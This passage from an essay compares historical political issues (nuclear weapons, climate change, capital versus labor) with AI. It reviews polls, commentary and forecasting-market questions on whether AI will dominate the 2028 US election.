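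People did mobilize when the harm was visible or close to home. In the 1950s parents learned that weapons tests were leaving radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground, which stopped most of the fallout. Protest declined, but the arsenals remained. Around 1980, ranchers and later the Mormon Church fought a plan to move MX missiles among thousands of shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, and Reagan dropped it in 1981. The missiles were dangerous wherever the government put them, but people who lived elsewhere had less reason to object.

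A policy that removes the visible part of a danger can therefore end public interest in the rest. Rules on the noise and electricity bills of data centers might end public interest in the other dangers of AI in this way. Voters also had no way to choose a world without Soviet missiles, and no large group had to give up its livelihood to keep the American ones. Nuclear weapons easily pass the tests of persistence and importance between states, but mostly fail the tests of public priority and party division. This supports Tomasik's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons.

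### Climate change

In 1965 Gallup gave Americans a list of national problems and asked which three the government should concentrate on. Seventeen percent chose air and water pollution. By 1970 the figure was 53 percent. The federal government created the Environmental Protection Agency that year and passed the main clean air and water laws by 1972. Downs was writing near the peak of this public concern.

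Climate change rose more slowly. In January 2009, 30% of Americans told Pew that global warming should be a top priority for the president and Congress, the lowest of 20 issues. In January 2020, 52% said the same of climate change. But when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, the share naming the environment as a whole has stayed in the low single digits in most polls this century. Ipsos, which lets people name several issues, recorded a much bigger jump in Britain. Forty percent named the environment in November 2021, the month of the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The share fell as energy bills rose.

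Democrats and Republicans in the United States split over climate change. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, proposed a limit on greenhouse gas emissions, but in Pew's 2020 survey only 21% of Republicans called climate change a top priority, compared with 78% of Democrats. Nearly everyone would prefer a stable climate, but the measures to achieve it impose costs on coal miners, oil companies and people who drive long distances, and these groups could organize in opposition. German environmentalists also organized, founding the Greens in 1980, and the party entered the national government in 1998.

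Downs's theory that people lose interest when they see what a solution costs doesn't fully explain this history. With climate change, those who would pay also fought back, and the parties then kept the conflict going while most voters were thinking about something else. The same could happen with AI. A rule that stopped a company from training its next system would cost a small number of founders and investors a great deal, and some of them already have super PACs. AI risk is more likely to divide the parties once someone in power seriously proposes a costly limit.

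### Capital and labor

De Garis compared species dominance to the question of who should own capital, so the conflict over capital is the best test of his idea. Gallup started asking about the most important problem only in the 1930s, too late to show how that conflict began. Even then, people named unemployment, strikes or prices rather than the ownership of capital. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Americans named some economic problem. Someone who searched such polls for "ownership of capital" would conclude that almost nobody cared about the issue that de Garis thought had defined the century.

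The conflict between labor and capital lasted because people felt the harm at every payday and knew who their opponents were. Workers had unions with dues, meeting halls and the power to stop production. They could also demand policies of every size, from an eight-hour day to state ownership of factories, so their parties always had something to promise next. After 1917, Russia had a government committed to abolishing private capital, and the conflict within countries reinforced the conflict between them. The issue weakened as union membership in the United States fell from about a third of workers in the mid-1950s to about a tenth, and as the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

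Some of the old distrust of big business survives. *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 37% of Americans called big business the greatest threat to the country, close to the highest figure in 60 years. In another version that added "big technology" as a choice, 32% picked it and 20% picked big business.

AI has no organization like the unions. People who lose work to it might join the older conflict over labor, which would revive labor politics without creating a separate politics of AI. *2028*, an essay by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane 2026), compares the next presidential election with that of 1932, when industrialization had left millions feeling powerless and Franklin Roosevelt offered a New Deal. But industrialization had been under way for decades by then. Voters turned to Roosevelt because of the Depression,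 when nearly a quarter of workers had no job. Lehane says he is thankful that there is no depression now, but the comparison is much weaker without one.

### The case that AI will dominate

Nuclear weapons and the climate changed slowly compared with AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expects that difference to decide whether AI dominates politics. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he cites two studies in which the abilities of the leading systems doubled about every four months, and calculates that the best AI will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election, or about eight doublings. But one of the studies measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and a system that can finish tasks 250 times as long wouldn't seem 250 times as powerful to voters. AI also improved enormously between the summers of 2023 and 2026, but Americans as a whole didn't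 become more concerned about it.

A voter would notice losing her job. McGuire quotes Sam Altman's warning of "real pain" as whole categories of jobs disappear. Chaffetz (2026), a former Republican congressman, expects these questions to push every other issue aside in *2028 election will be a referendum on our AI-dominated future*, so this isn't only a Democratic hope. But an accountant whose firm stops hiring may tell a pollster that the problem is jobs, prices or the president rather than AI. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, making people more anxious about the economy without becoming the main subject, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

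Incidents can change public priorities quickly. In October 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem. An AI system that killed thousands of people would probably have a similar effect. Yet within ten years the share naming terrorism had fallen back to the low single digits, although the agencies and laws that Congress had created in response to the September 11 attacks remained. The July break-in had no comparable effect. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October 2026, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote.

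Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, report that figure but think campaign spending suggests otherwise. Technology and AI came sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. One ad in Montana showed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. According to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads attacking technology companies or data centers. Campaigns don't usually spend money on subjects they think voters ignore. But they also copy each other, and the campaigns that advertised most against data centers don't seem to have benefited.

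Brad Carson, who co-founded the donor network Public First, argues that an issue can swing elections if a small group of voters cares intensely about it. Hashim and colleagues make the same point, citing guns and abortion, which have never been top-five issues for most voters. The comparison may make the AI safety movement look stronger than it is. Gun clubs and churches have spent decades turning gun owners and abortion opponents into reliable voters, while people worried about superintelligence usually have no similar organization and are connected only by newsletters.

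Politicians responded quickly to warnings from insiders in September. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a race to build a "death machine", and Representative Ro Khanna wanted criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Politicians risk little by making such statements, and experts can wait a long time for a stronger response. The climate scientist James Hansen told the Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, but it finished last on Pew's list 21 years later.

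### The case that it won't

Ben Smith, the editor of the news site Semafor, made the skeptical case in spring 2026. He pointed out that 70% of Americans told Gallup they didn't want a local AI data center, but fewer than 1% volunteered computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Semafor's *A corruption election* calls the AI backlash a "polling artifact" and says that anger at technology companies after 2017 never mattered much in national elections. Smith expected corruption to matter more, and the November exit polls supported his prediction.

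He was probably too dismissive of the backlash, since it changed what governors and senators promised. Living costs were the other major rival in 2026, and they won't stay the top concern forever. An issue can also reshape politics while ranking low among people's concerns, as climate change did.

A more fundamental argument is that Americans agree too much about AI to fight over it, since most people in both parties want it under human control. But people who share that goal can still disagree about what to give up for it. The AP-NORC poll found Republicans more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more likely to stress the environment. In polling that Lehane cites, 66% of voters support continued AI development, most of them with stronger safeguards, while 24% want a pause. The wording of that polling deserves suspicion because a pause would apply to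 Lehane's employer, but the split is plausible.

The possible candidates for 2028 already disagree about AI regulation. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance thinks heavy regulation would help China and shut out small companies, and that he called AI executives' requests for oversight a possible "Trojan horse". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wants no new data centers until strong rules are in place.

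Lehane expects a further dispute over whether AI systems are conscious and whether people must stay in charge, which is close to de Garis's question. Opinion is lopsided so far, with 81% in his polling saying AI couldn't have a soul and 15% saying it could. Fifteen percent would be a large base for a movement if those people cared enough, but saying AI could have a soul is very different from wanting it to replace us.

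AI might also become so bound up with other issues that nobody votes on it separately. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) treats AI as something that will worsen inequality, spread misinformation, and either strain or relieve the national debt. An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argues that the debate about humans versus machines has had limited political influence, and that a populist campaign against AI companies would do better. If so, politicians could win elections on AI without ever mentioning superintelligence.

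The labor movement suggests how AI could come to dominate politics. Wages, hours, housing and pensions were separate complaints until parties tied them together and blamed them on the owners of capital. A party could do the same with complaints about electricity bills, layoffs and chatbots, which would make AI in general a dominant issue. It would do less to make loss of control over AI a dominant issue, because a party that wins by promising lower bills has no particular reason to limit what researchers build.

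The last argument is that a candidate can't credibly offer an American halt if it would only give China the lead, just as nobody running in 1984 could offer a world without Soviet missiles. McGuire himself calls a strict pause politically unsustainable. Yet slightly fewer than half of Americans told AP-NORC that competing with China on AI was very or extremely important, far fewer than said so about human control. The rivalry may limit voters' choices at home, but it also gives governments a lasting reason to bargain and quarrel over AI, so AI could become central to relations between states even if it never becomes central to elections.

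### Forecasts for 2028

In his essay, published the day after the midterms, Lehane declared that AI was already the number-one issue of 2028. McGuire had made nearly the same prediction earlier in the year. Both men work on AI policy and would become more important if they were right. Hashim, who edits an AI newsletter, was more careful. He concluded on October 30 that 2026 probably wasn't the AI election, but he was less sure about 2028. In *Data centres to deepfakes*, Bloomberg reporters Birnbaum and Allison also expected AI to play a bigger role in 2028 than in the midterms.

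The most useful forecast is a conditional one by the economic commentator James Pethokoukis. He wrote in February 2026 that AI would be the central issue if it automated most office work within 18 months, or if people increasingly felt that self-improving systems were slipping beyond human oversight. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The end of work?*, makes an exception for a war with China over Taiwan. Anyone can check the first condition in August 2027. The second is vaguer, though the events of July and September 2026 brought it somewhat closer.

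Forecasting websites ask narrower questions. On Metaculus, people submit estimates and the site combines them. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

| Question about 2028 | Site and date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI or its side effects, such as job loss, be among voters' top five issues? | Manifold, December 2025 | 58% chance |
| Will AI be a top-three political issue for voters? | Manifold, April 2026 | 52% chance |
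| Will AI be at least as big a political issue as abortion? | Manifold, November 2025 and February 2026 | 70%, then 80% chance |
| Will AI rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's most-important-problem poll? | Manifold, November 2025 and February 2026 | 57%, then 67% chance |
| What share of Americans will name AI or computer technology as the most important problem in January? | Metaculus, 2025 and July 2026 | 19.3%, then 11.7% |

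The top-five question depends on how many people tell Gallup that an issue is extremely or very important to their vote. As in the 2026 exit poll, AI could do well on this question even if almost nobody put it first. The comparison with abortion in the most-important-problem poll is less demanding than it sounds, because abortion usually gets only a few percent there.

Manifold's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue* includes a dispute over how to measure AI's political importance. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 20% chance that AI would overtake abortion as a political issue by 2028. He later saw a survey in which AI seemed to have done so already, and said his prediction had failed if the survey was to be taken seriously. A commenter objected that people pick AI from a list because it sounds important, and guessed that only about 1% would name it unprompted.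 The 2026 polls suggest that the commenter was about right.

Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) is the hardest test of the five, and the site plans to settle it on February 1, 2028. Reaching 11.7% from Gallup's figure of under 1% would take at least an elevenfold rise in under two years. It would also put AI among the leading answers, given that immigration stood at 14% and inflation at 9%, as one Metaculus forecaster noted. The estimate fell between 2025 and July 2026, while the chances of AI matching abortion rose on Manifold. The two groups may have been predicting different things, namely how many people will put AI first and how much politicians will argue about it.

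None of these forecasts can settle a claim about a century. Americans fought the 1896 presidential election largely over whether to coin silver freely, and within a few elections the issue had almost disappeared. In Britain, a party that trade unions had just helped to found won two seats in the 1900 general election. It took the name Labour in 1906 and formed a government in 1924.
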